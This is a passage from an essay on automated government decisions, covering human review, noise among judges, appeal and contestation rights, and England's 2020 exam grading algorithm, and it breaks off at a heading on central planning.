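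Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. If the reviewer cannot understand a score, his approval does not help anyone else understand it. If he understands it because he is an expert, ordinary citizens must defer to him, and a small group of experts ends up with the authority. Danaher admits that people already defer to experts in much of public life, but he sees this as a compromise that society should move beyond if it can. He may be asking too much. A claimant who cannot follow a formula may still understand an official's reasons when they are given in plain words, as long as those are the real reasons for the decision.

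*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges the link between opacity and illegitimacy. It argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. This argument has limited force for allocation systems, because the agency that uses the software still has duties, such as holding the hearing that *Goldberg* requires.

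Danaher's argument supports understandable rules, and public debate about them, more than it supports a human decision in each case. Portugal's benefit calculators, which apply a legal formula that citizens can use themselves, largely meet his conditions without an official deciding anything. Requiring an official to sign off an unintelligible score would not meet them. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that limiting officials' discretion could protect minorities from unconscious bias. He does not endorse it, because programmers can build the same bias into software, but he thinks societies must weigh possible gains in fairness against the loss of participation.

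### Someone to answer for the result

If an official refuses Dina a place, she can ask him why and complain to his manager, who can discipline him. She can do none of this with software. Elish (2019) grants in *Moral Crumple Zones* that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society cannot hold machines to account in ways that contribute to justice.

Elish draws on Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described several barriers to accountability in computing. When many people contribute to a system, none of them seems responsible for a failure. People also blame bugs or the computer itself, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. If each refusal carried an official's name, Dina would at least know whom to ask.

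But responsibility does not require a person to make every decision. The head of the agency could answer for the whole system, including its errors. She could defend the rule about dropouts, but she would not know why Dina in particular was refused, so someone would have to look into the case when Dina asked. According to the argument from responsibility, then, the agency needs a named person in charge of the system and a human who can investigate and correct a decision on request.

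### Only a person may refuse

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes an asymmetric rule for humanitarian aid. The software may rank households and queue them for human review, but it may not reject anyone by itself. A person sets the weight of each criterion, judges the cases and can veto the software's suggestions. The person can also ask why a household has its rank, because the weights are directly readable.

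Nowak accepts a role for software in these decisions. Humanitarian appeals in 2025 raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested, and he thinks nobody could set priorities by hand on that scale. But the software can miss many eligible people. In Togo, a cash programme called Novissi used mobile-phone data to identify the poorest households, and Nowak reports that it missed 53 per cent of those eligible in a rural evaluation. A survey-based test would have missed about 37 per cent, but it required a social registry that Togo lacked.

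Treating refusals differently makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave a family without food, and the family may never learn that a mistake occurred, whereas a mistaken approval costs the programme money. The rule also fits the arguments from individual justice and mercy, and in the earlier example it needs 18 officials instead of 45. However, Nowak has trained his model only on a simulated population, so his results cannot show whether the rule would protect real households.

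A fixed budget makes the rule easy to defeat. Suppose 1,000 households are in the queue and there is money for 300. The reviewers start at the top, approve the first 300 and run out of money. The household in 900th place gets nothing, though nobody has rejected it or even opened its file. To prevent this, the programme could treat every household left without aid at the end of a funding round as refused, and require a person to decide each case before the money is gone. The reviewers would then have to read the other 700 files.

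The rule also needs a definition of refusal. If software awards twenty hours of care to someone who asked for forty, a person should have to approve the reduction. Otherwise, agencies could avoid the rule by awarding everyone one hour. A person should also have to approve an agency's demand for repayment of a benefit that its software granted by mistake. The rule hardly works in assignment systems. The planner gave Ana, Ben and Cara a job each and refused nobody, yet Ana did not get the job she wanted.

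### Blame without control

Elish objects that a human at the end of an automated process can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person instead protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The plant's designers and managers received less attention, although the managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

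Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the failure counts as the pilot's. A benefits agency could likewise call its software safe because an official confirms every refusal, then blame the official for each wrongful one, even if he had a minute per case and saw only a score.

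Elish's evidence comes from a few highly publicised accidents, and she does not claim that every automated system misplaces blame. When a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Errors in benefits also tend to emerge slowly, so newspapers may be less likely to blame caseworkers, but managers can still discipline them. If officials risk more blame for overriding the software than for agreeing with it, they have a reason to agree, and claimants suffer as a result.

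Defenders of human decisions can reply that officials who take responsibility must also have control. Elish's cases suggest what control requires. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information and authority to correct the problem. The Air France pilots had enough information, but two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, and pilots' skills decline when automation takes over. Officials who decide whether to refuse a claim therefore need the full file, a way to contact the claimant and the power to overturn the software's result without a supervisor's permission. They also need enough time, and regular practice at deciding cases without the software. These conditions would make it fair to hold officials responsible, but would not guarantee that they catch the mistakes.

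Even then, he should answer only for what he controls. He can correct Dina's case, but he did not write the rule about dropouts, and he could not answer for the planner's decision to ignore Ana's wishes. The people who made those choices should be named and answer for them.

An agency that will not pay for real control might do better to leave the official out of the decision. Elish reports that Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in difficult situations. A benefits agency could likewise admit that its refusals are automated and make a senior official answerable for them. Those who believe a person must decide would say that such an agency should not automate refusals at all. One official can sign 400 refusals in a day at one minute each, but real control over that many would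 take eighteen officials, so the agency would have to pay for seventeen more.

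## The view that the machine should decide and people should rarely overrule it

Eighteen officials with full files and enough time could still disagree about the same claim, so the result would depend partly on which official handled it. Some psychologists and lawyers see this as a reason to let a machine decide wherever it does better than the officials, and to correct its errors by improving it, only rarely overruling it in individual cases.

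### The same case on different desks

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain it through target shooting in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A team is biased if its shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter around it.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, took up the subject after seeing how differently insurance underwriters judged identical cases. Executives expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 per cent, but they varied by about 55 per cent, according to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Kahneman calls this kind of test a noise audit. An organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a number and measures how much the numbers vary. It doesn't need to know the right answer,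 because if the judgments differ, their errors must differ too.

Kahneman suggests that a rule could replace the person for simple judgments. He mentions the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies, which he says removes noise among doctors almost completely. For complex work such as judging, he would keep human judgment but have people assess each aspect of a case separately before forming an overall view. He therefore only partly supports letting the machine decide, though one of his examples strengthens the case for it. American sentencing guidelines constrained judges from the 1980s until 2005, when they became advisory. Judges were happier after the change, but noise returned to roughly its earlier level.

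### Judges in the same building

When courts assign cases at random, their records come close to a noise audit. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed records of American asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. Each court assigns nearly all its cases to judges at random, so judges who hear many cases should receive similar mixtures of strong and weak claims. For a closer comparison, the researchers looked at applicants of one nationality in one court.

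| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. Comparing the most extreme judges exaggerates the usual difference between them, but in Los Angeles 45 per cent of the judges granted Chinese claims at either less than half or more than one and a half times the court's average rate. Chance differences in the cases they were assigned cannot plausibly explain this, since the judges with the highest and lowest rates had each heard more than a hundred such cases.

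A judge's background also mattered. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8 per cent of cases and male judges in 37.3 per cent. Judges who had worked for the immigration authorities for eleven or more years granted it in 31.3 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for those who had never worked there. None of this establishes which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge who grants asylum unusually often may be deciding fairly, while the average reflects many judges who are not.

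The gaps have persisted. TRAC, a research project that collects government records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025 in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent in New York. These figures combine all nationalities, so differences in caseload may explain some of the range.

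Disability benefits show the same pattern in a system closer to those agencies automate. Judges at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) hear appeals from people refused disability payments. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency normally assigns these cases in rotation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a statistical model to hold constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. Its report *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. SSA officials replied that the variation was not surprising, given how complex the appeals are.

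More recent but cruder figures come from Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a commercial tabulation of SSA data. It gives approval rates from 8.6 to 98.2 per cent for 1,000 judges in the year to July 2026, without adjusting for the kinds of case they heard.

People can reduce noise without a machine, though slowly. A conference paper on the GAO analysis, also called *Social Security Disability*, found that the variation among about 1,500 judges narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that the GAO attributed the narrowing to better quality checks and more training. But the judges also became much stricter. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* reports that the approval rate on appeal fell by more than 20 points between 2008 and 2014, partly because of a training initiative.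 Measuring how much judges disagree cannot show whether they were too generous before or too harsh afterwards.

### Adding up the errors

Kahneman and his co-authors combine the two kinds of error in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error is the difference between a decision and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they typically lie from that average. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors.

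Suppose every claimant needs 20 hours of home care a week. Half the officials award 16 hours and the other half award 22, so their errors are −4 and +2. The average error, or bias, is −1 hour. Each error is 3 hours from that average, so the noise is 3. The formula adds the squares of the bias and the noise, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. Averaging the squared errors, 16 and 4, also gives 10. The two methods always agree because deviations from an average add up to zero, as −3 and +3 do here.

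Now suppose a machine awards everyone 17.5 hours. It has no noise and a bias of 2.5, so its mean squared error is 6.25.

| | Officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours awarded | 16 or 22 | 17.5 |
| Bias | 1 hour too few | 2.5 hours too few |
| Noise | 3 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 10 | 6.25 |
| Claimants with too few hours | Half | All |
| Average shortfall per claimant | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |

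The machine has the lower mean squared error, but it gives every claimant too few hours. Squaring counts an hour too many the same as an hour too few, and it gives large errors much more weight than small ones. If extra hours for one claimant do not help another who cannot get out of bed, the average shortfall may be the better measure, and the officials' is smaller. A defender of the machine can answer that its worst-treated claimant is 2.5 hours short, while the officials' is 4 hours short. Choosing between these measures means choosing an objective, and the formula already assumes one.

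The officials' errors are also easier to notice. Two claimants with the same needs who compare awards of 16 and 22 hours can tell that at least one award is wrong, even if neither knows the right figure. With the machine both get 17.5 hours, so comparing awards does not reveal the error. Kahneman says people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman, whereas noise appears only in statistics. That is true when somebody knows the reason for the decision, but an award of 17.5 hours looks like any other, and to prove it wrong a claimant must establish that she needs 20. The agency has little incentive to help her, because its average award has dropped from 19 hours to 17.5.

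Recent events in the immigration courts raise the same difficulty. Judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The government had replaced much of the bench, but three quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026 were also denying a larger share by the end. TRAC gives no figure for the spread among judges that month, but judges who refuse nearly everyone have little room to differ, and a court that refused every applicant would have no noise, whatever the merits of the claims.

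The example favours the machine by assuming that it misses by the same amount for everyone, which real software rarely does. Suppose instead that it gives half the claimants exactly what they need and leaves the other half, whose circumstances its designers did not foresee, 5 hours short. The average error is still 2.5 hours, and two people with identical files still get identical awards. But the squared errors are now 0 and 25, and their average of 12.5 is worse than the officials' 10. An agency that published only its average error and its perfect consistency would hide this.

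### Compared with real officials

A machine that gives people less than they are owed may still be better than the officials it would replace. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that governments should make this comparison. Human brains, and the procedures by which committees and agencies reach decisions, are also complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, the faults that critics find in software. Officials forget things, get tired and hold racial prejudices, and groups of them fall into groupthink. They are also slow. In early 2022 the US tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear the backlog.

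Coglianese and Lai set conditions for letting machines decide, which they summarise in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022). An agency must be able to specify its goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and check that the software improves on the existing process. Asylum would probably fail the first condition, because nobody has an agreed measure of a correct asylum decision against which to test a program. Some of the most striking evidence of human noise therefore comes from decisions that Coglianese and Lai's conditions would keep away from machines. *Refugee Roulette* itself recommends better training and stronger, more independent appeals.

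Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, draws a similar boundary. He would use machines for frequent decisions with enough past cases to support good predictions, including decisions about welfare, hiring and bail, but not for decisions with an ethical component. Where machines are suitable, he thinks preferring people can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes under community pressure, and the people who took over the decisions found far fewer.

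Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. He means a decision by software that does not rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets common industry standards. This is broader than the statistical sense of calibration, in which, for example, three in ten of the people a model gives a 30 per cent risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. He also suggests that benefit claimants might find a program less humiliating to deal with than a welfare office, but he has no evidence from claimants.

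The proposal would help someone whose score came from bad data, but not Ana, whose complaint was about the planner's objective. Its reference to industry standards is also weak, since those standards may be low. Huq acknowledges that many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) challenge the comparison between human and automated decisions, arguing that automated ones often depend too heavily on what can be counted and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. An official who awards home care might consider how frightened a claimant is of falling, while a program counts recorded falls. If the official and the program are assessing different things, a lower error rate on the program's measure does not make it the better decision-maker. This objection is stronger for care needs than for arithmetic on a tax return.

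### When overruling adds errors

If the machine is usually right, a reviewer needs to be very good to improve on it. Suppose 40 of the software's 400 daily refusals are wrong. A hundred people appeal, ten of whom were wrongly refused, and the reviewer judges four cases in five correctly. The reviewer corrects 8 of the 10 wrongful refusals but also reverses 18 of the 90 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 50. With this reviewer, appeals reduce the number of wrong decisions only if the software got more than a fifth of the appealed cases wrong.

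Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives a similar warning about school grades. If objections come mostly from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, lenient reviewers may raise those grades and make grading less accurate overall. The essay therefore recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

The example assumes that all errors matter equally. If a wrongful refusal does more than two and a quarter times as much harm as a wrongful approval, correcting 8 wrongful refusals outweighs making 18 wrongful approvals. The result also depends on how accurate reviewers are, which studies of managers who overrule hiring tests have measured. Some errors are obvious to anyone who looks. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged, and who was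 denied housing assistance until one conscientious person examined the result. An override limited to plain mistakes of fact would have been enough to help her, without letting reviewers substitute their own judgment in ordinary cases.

### One rule to repair

Defenders of the machine can reasonably reply to the worry about shared errors that a single rule is easier to audit and repair than thousands of officials. An auditor can run thousands of invented claimants through a program, changing one detail at a time. If she finds that it awards everyone 2.5 hours too few, a programmer can add 2.5 hours, and the mean squared error falls from 6.25 to zero. Telling all the officials to add one hour would remove their bias but not their noise, so their mean squared error would fall only from 10 to 9.

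But an auditor checking for bias, unlike one checking for noise, needs to know that the right answer is 20. When software predicts an event such as loan repayment, the outcome later supplies part of the answer, though lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. For care needs, somebody competent has to assess a sample of claimants thoroughly and independently of the program, so even a fully automated agency would need some skilled assessors.

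The repair is also harder when the errors fall unevenly. If half the claimants get 5 hours too few and the rest get the right amount, adding 2.5 hours for everyone leaves the first half 2.5 hours short and gives the others 2.5 hours too many. The auditor must find out which claimants the program misjudges, and claimants' objections are one of the few ways to learn what the form left out. A government that removes overrides for consistency, as Australia's did in care funding, needs another way to collect that information. Errors also do more harm if many employers share one model, because an applicant it misjudges may have nowhere else to apply.

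People who can easily repair a rule can also easily make it worse. In the immigration courts, 279 judges from a bench of 735 resigned or lost their jobs over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the government had to recruit replacements. If software had been deciding asylum claims, whoever controlled it could have produced a similar rise in refusals by changing one threshold.

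## The view that decisions must be open to challenge, whoever makes them

If a government can refuse many more claims by changing one threshold, claimants need a way to challenge the change. An official's signature on each refusal may not help them, and a low average error won't. Several lawyers and philosophers therefore care less about who decides than about whether the affected person can dispute a decision and get it changed.

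### Rules that nobody adopted

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) starts from a distinction in American administrative law. An agency deciding about one person owes her notice and a chance to be heard, while an agency making a rule for everyone generally has to publish a proposal and take comments. Software decides individual cases and makes rules at the same time, so a programmer's mistranslation of a policy becomes a rule that nobody published or debated, and it applies to thousands of future cases.

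Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. A software fault may also have made it apply illegal income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. CBMS kept no record of the rules it used to reach each result, so a patient who got a hearing would have struggled to find or prove the fault.

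Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail of the facts, the rule applied at each step and the person who entered the data. Hearing officers would receive training on automation bias and explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Agencies would publish their source code. They would also test the software before launch and after every policy change, using invented cases written by independent policy experts. Publishing the code helps most when the software applies written rules, like Colorado's. With a learned model, people would probably learn more from the tests than from the code.

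Citron also wants courts applying the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test to weigh the cost of having an expert examine a program against the benefit to everyone a fault affects, not just the person bringing the challenge. If an expert costs $60,000, the expense looks absurd for one person's benefit, but if the expert finds a fault that affects 3,000 people, it comes to $20 for each person whose case the agency can correct. Her argument is persuasive once somebody has found a fault, but a court has to decide whether to pay the expert before anyone knows there is one.

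### What the person needs to know

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases that right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules and get mistakes corrected. The interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others have authority over them. It does not depend on computers being involved. Her main example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the state executes Josef K. without telling him the charge.

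Someone who wants to qualify next time needs to know what kind of behaviour tends to satisfy the rule, but disputing a refusal requires knowing the rule itself and the reasons for it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants with as little evidence would have done nothing, because they would not have known why the test was supposed to matter.

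An explanation of the general method can be enough, without the details of the individual calculation. In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, software looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. If a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the software would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would then seem to have claimed money she was not owed. Once she knows the method, she can use her payslips to dispute the debt.

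*Beyond Explanation* sets a more demanding standard and gives a harder example. A person told "your risk score was 0.73" cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it. This is compatible with the Australian example, because the claimant there already had the evidence she needed and lacked only the rule, whereas a person with a risk score has nothing of their own to compare it with.

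The usual way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that gives similar results. Vredenburgh concedes that such an explanation can be inaccurate and give people a false sense of understanding. When the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or decides entitlements, she would forbid opaque methods that prevent people from learning how to satisfy the rules. She allows vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, partly because one employer's refusal matters less than the loss of an entitlement. That reason is weaker if many employers use the same model.

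### What everyone else needs to know

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who exercise power owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, not only to the person who was refused. Citizens authorise some people to govern within limits that citizens set. If citizens cannot find out whether officials keep to those limits, their authorisation resembles consent to something they know nothing about.

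Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of the draw. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. She has no way to tell him from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority, even though the draw selected him.

On this view an agency must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules its system applies, what evidence the system uses and who authorised it, though it need not explain every decision. Lazar also wants to know whether engineers had several models that performed about equally well but would have refused different people. If they picked one arbitrarily, a refused applicant could check every fact in her file without discovering that the choice was arbitrary.

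If an unauthorised system rightly refuses a claimant, she may have no complaint of her own, but the public still has one. Individual legal rights are a poor tool for that kind of complaint. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out that the GDPR's explanation and contestation rights serve the individual and were not designed for general public transparency, which will often require a lawsuit. A public explanation could help Ana more than a private one, since voters who learned that the planner ignored everyone's wishes could demand a different objective.

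The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to the reasons for a particular bureaucratic decision, and no right to an explanation based on the idea that governments must justify themselves to citizens. Even if that is correct, a legislature that lets people appeal decisions has a practical reason to require explanations, because people can hardly judge whether to appeal without them.

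### Four models of contestation

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside audits and other system-wide regulation. They sort existing rights by two features. The first is whether the law fixes the steps, including deadlines and the form of a complaint, or leaves them to whoever runs the process. The second is whether the law also sets the grounds on which a challenge should succeed. The four processes they study fit roughly as follows.

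| | Steps fixed in advance | Steps left open |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | US takedown rules for online copyright | GDPR right to contest |
| Process and grounds | US credit card billing disputes | EU "right to be forgotten" |

American cardholders have 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within 90, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. Under American copyright law, a website that removes a video after a complaint must restore it within a set period if the uploader objects and the copyright owner does not sue, but the website does not have to decide who is right.

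Europeans can ask a search engine to remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about them, but the search company designs the procedure and makes the first decision. The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions but doesn't specify the steps or grounds, so a lender could look at a complaint briefly and send the same answer. For benefits, the credit card model seems the best of the four. Claimants need to know what to do and by when, and an agency under pressure to save money should not design its own complaints process.

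### A challenge from start to finish

Suppose Eva receives 30 hours of home care a week, and her care agency's new software cuts this to 20. The software adds two hours for each fall in the past year, but counts only falls in hospital records. Eva fell five times, and a visiting nurse treated her at home each time.

First, she should get a letter telling her that software calculated the cut, when it takes effect, how to challenge it and by what date. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a procedure by Lyons and colleagues that treats notice of the decision and notice of the right to contest it as separate steps. An agency can easily give the first notice without the second.

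The letter should also give reasons specific enough for Eva to know what to look for, such as "We add two hours for each fall and found none." "Your assessed needs have changed" would be useless to her. She then needs access to her file and to the audit trail, which would show that the count of zero falls came from a hospital database. If a learned model had produced the result, her adviser would need to rerun the model with different facts to find out which ones mattered.

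Eva should then have a chance to answer, with the nurse's notes and in her own words. She should not have to prove that the software is faulty. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* notes that human rights bodies have shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when only the authorities know the relevant facts, and suggests that this arguably covers AI systems. If so, the agency would have to justify Eva's zero.

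The cut should not take effect until someone has decided Eva's challenge, because she may be unable to wash or eat properly while she waits. *Goldberg* requires the same for welfare payments. Suspending a cut costs the agency money when the challenge fails, but if the agency can later bill claimants for the extra hours, some will be too frightened to challenge. Suspension also doesn't help a new applicant like Dina, who has no place to keep. The training scheme could hold a place open for her, but somebody else would have to wait for it.

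Whoever reviews the challenge must be independent of the agency and able to restore the ten hours. A reviewer that can only send the case back may leave Eva with the same result from the same software. Ideally, the reviewer could also rule that counting only hospital falls is unlawful. Ana would still lose, because the objective she disputes is lawful.

Last, the agency should correct the rule for everyone else. If 3,000 claimants had falls treated at home and one in twenty challenges the result, individual rulings can help at most 150 of them. The body that rules on a challenge should therefore send its ruling to a named person in charge of the software, with a deadline for fixing the rule and reopening past decisions without waiting for people to apply. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.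 But an agency that has been underpaying people saves money by leaving the error alone, so it should be required to make these corrections.

### Who can afford to challenge

This procedure is very hard for someone who struggles to get out of bed. People with money, education and time are better placed to use it, so a universal right could mostly benefit those who need it least. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a related pattern, in which the well-off get human lawyers and a select few social media users get human review, while everyone else gets automated approximations.

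Vredenburgh accepts that people cannot be expected to master every institution that governs them, so she proposes giving them free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson said that claimants used to call a caseworker, who would tell them which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call.

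An advocate can also notice patterns across cases that a single client can't. Eva sees a zero in one file, but someone who advises forty people with the same zero will suspect the database. Vredenburgh argues that using advocates lowers costs, since one expert can collect the evidence once for many clients. Advocates would still cost money, and an agency that automated to cut staff may not want to hire people to help claimants dispute the results. They should probably have separate funding and a different employer.

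The design of the procedure can also reduce the work for claimants. Eva has less to do if her hours continue automatically, the agency bears the burden of proof and a correction reaches people who never complained. But somebody still has to bring the first challenge, and the people whose cases contain the worst errors may be the least able to do so.

### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

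Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would put the burden on the institution from the start. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they rely on reviewers for a job people mostly cannot do. He also thinks such policies make bad systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then told critics that it was only a "second opinion".

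Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify doing so in writing. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning transparent and rigorously tested for the task.

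| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |

Where the table gives "mostly or only people", an algorithm may play a part if rigorous research shows that it helps. An agency that plans to combine people and an algorithm must test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who will use it, and monitor it after launch.

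The agency then publishes its justification and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment process already used for new regulations.

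American courts can sometimes enforce public notice requirements when a state adopts software. Bellovin's *Contestability* discusses the *Ledgerwood* case in Arkansas, where the state had adopted a new formula for home care hours without proper public notice. Claimants could challenge the formula on that ground without proving an error in each person's hours.

A challenge like Eva's comes after the harm and concerns whether the agency treated one person correctly. Green's review would happen before anyone is harmed, wouldn't depend on a sick or frightened claimant complaining, and could reject the system's objective itself. Ana could attend the meeting and argue that workers' wishes should count. But a council can approve a system that harms a small or unpopular group, and reviewers might not foresee the part Eva's nurse played in her case. Green's proposal would reduce the number of people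 who need an appeal, but those who still need one would have to rely on another law.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. The estimates were generous overall. For all but small groups, Ofqual set them aside and calculated how many of each grade a school should receive. The core of the formula was:

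P = C + r(q − p)

P is the predicted share of the school's pupils at a given grade in a subject, and C is the share who achieved it in recent years. Ofqual used pupils' earlier exam results to predict q, the share for the 2020 group, and p, the share for the previous groups. The term r is the fraction of pupils with earlier results on record.

Suppose 10 per cent of a school's maths pupils usually got the top grade, when their results in earlier exams would have predicted 14 per cent. This year's pupils all have earlier results on record, and those predict 19 per cent. P, the predicted share of top grades, is then 10 + (19 − 14), or 15 per cent. In a group of twenty, the first three pupils in the ranking get the top grade and the fourth does not, however good her work. Ofqual then made adjustments to keep national results in line with earlier years. For very small groups it used the teachers'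 estimates, which helped private schools because they more often have small classes.

Ofqual released the results for A levels, the exams that decide most university places, on 13 August. Of the grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teachers' estimates: 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. Pupils could not appeal themselves, but their schools could appeal on grounds such as wrong data or past results that were a poor guide to that year's pupils. A talented pupil at an ordinary school with accurate records had no obvious ground for appeal. The government promised appeals based on mock exams, and Ofqual published rules for these on 15 August but withdrew them the same day.

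Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and campaigners prepared legal challenges. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade, and nobody had to apply. The change also covered the exams for sixteen-year-olds, whose results came out three days later.

The protesting pupils had advantages that Eva would lack. Hundreds of thousands of them got their results on the same morning, and they knew each other and could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected. Care claimants receive their letters separately and may never meet.

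The remedy also caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or A*, the top two, rose from about 25 per cent across the UK in 2019 to about 38 per cent in 2020, and pupils with cautious teachers were at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. Universities had already given places to other applicants based on the calculated grades. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but some universities still ran out of room and asked applicants to wait a year.

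Ofqual had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. The consultation was not the kind of review Green has in mind, because Ofqual published the full details of the model only on results day, too late for outsiders to test it. If an elected body had seen the figures in July, it would have known that almost two in five grades would fall below the teachers' estimates. It might have approved the model anyway, since ministers wanted results comparable with earlier years and defended the grades until two days before they withdrew them.

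## The dispute over a single computer planner

Ofqual graded a whole country with one formula, but universities still chose their students and students chose where to apply. A central allocator, a single authority that assigns jobs or resources across a whole society or sector, would make such choices itself. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any authority could do this well.

The argument involves four problems that people often treat as one. The planner has to compute a plan, collect the data for it, get truthful reports from people who may gain by lying, and choose what the plan should maximise. Faster computers mainly help with the first.

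### Planning with and without prices

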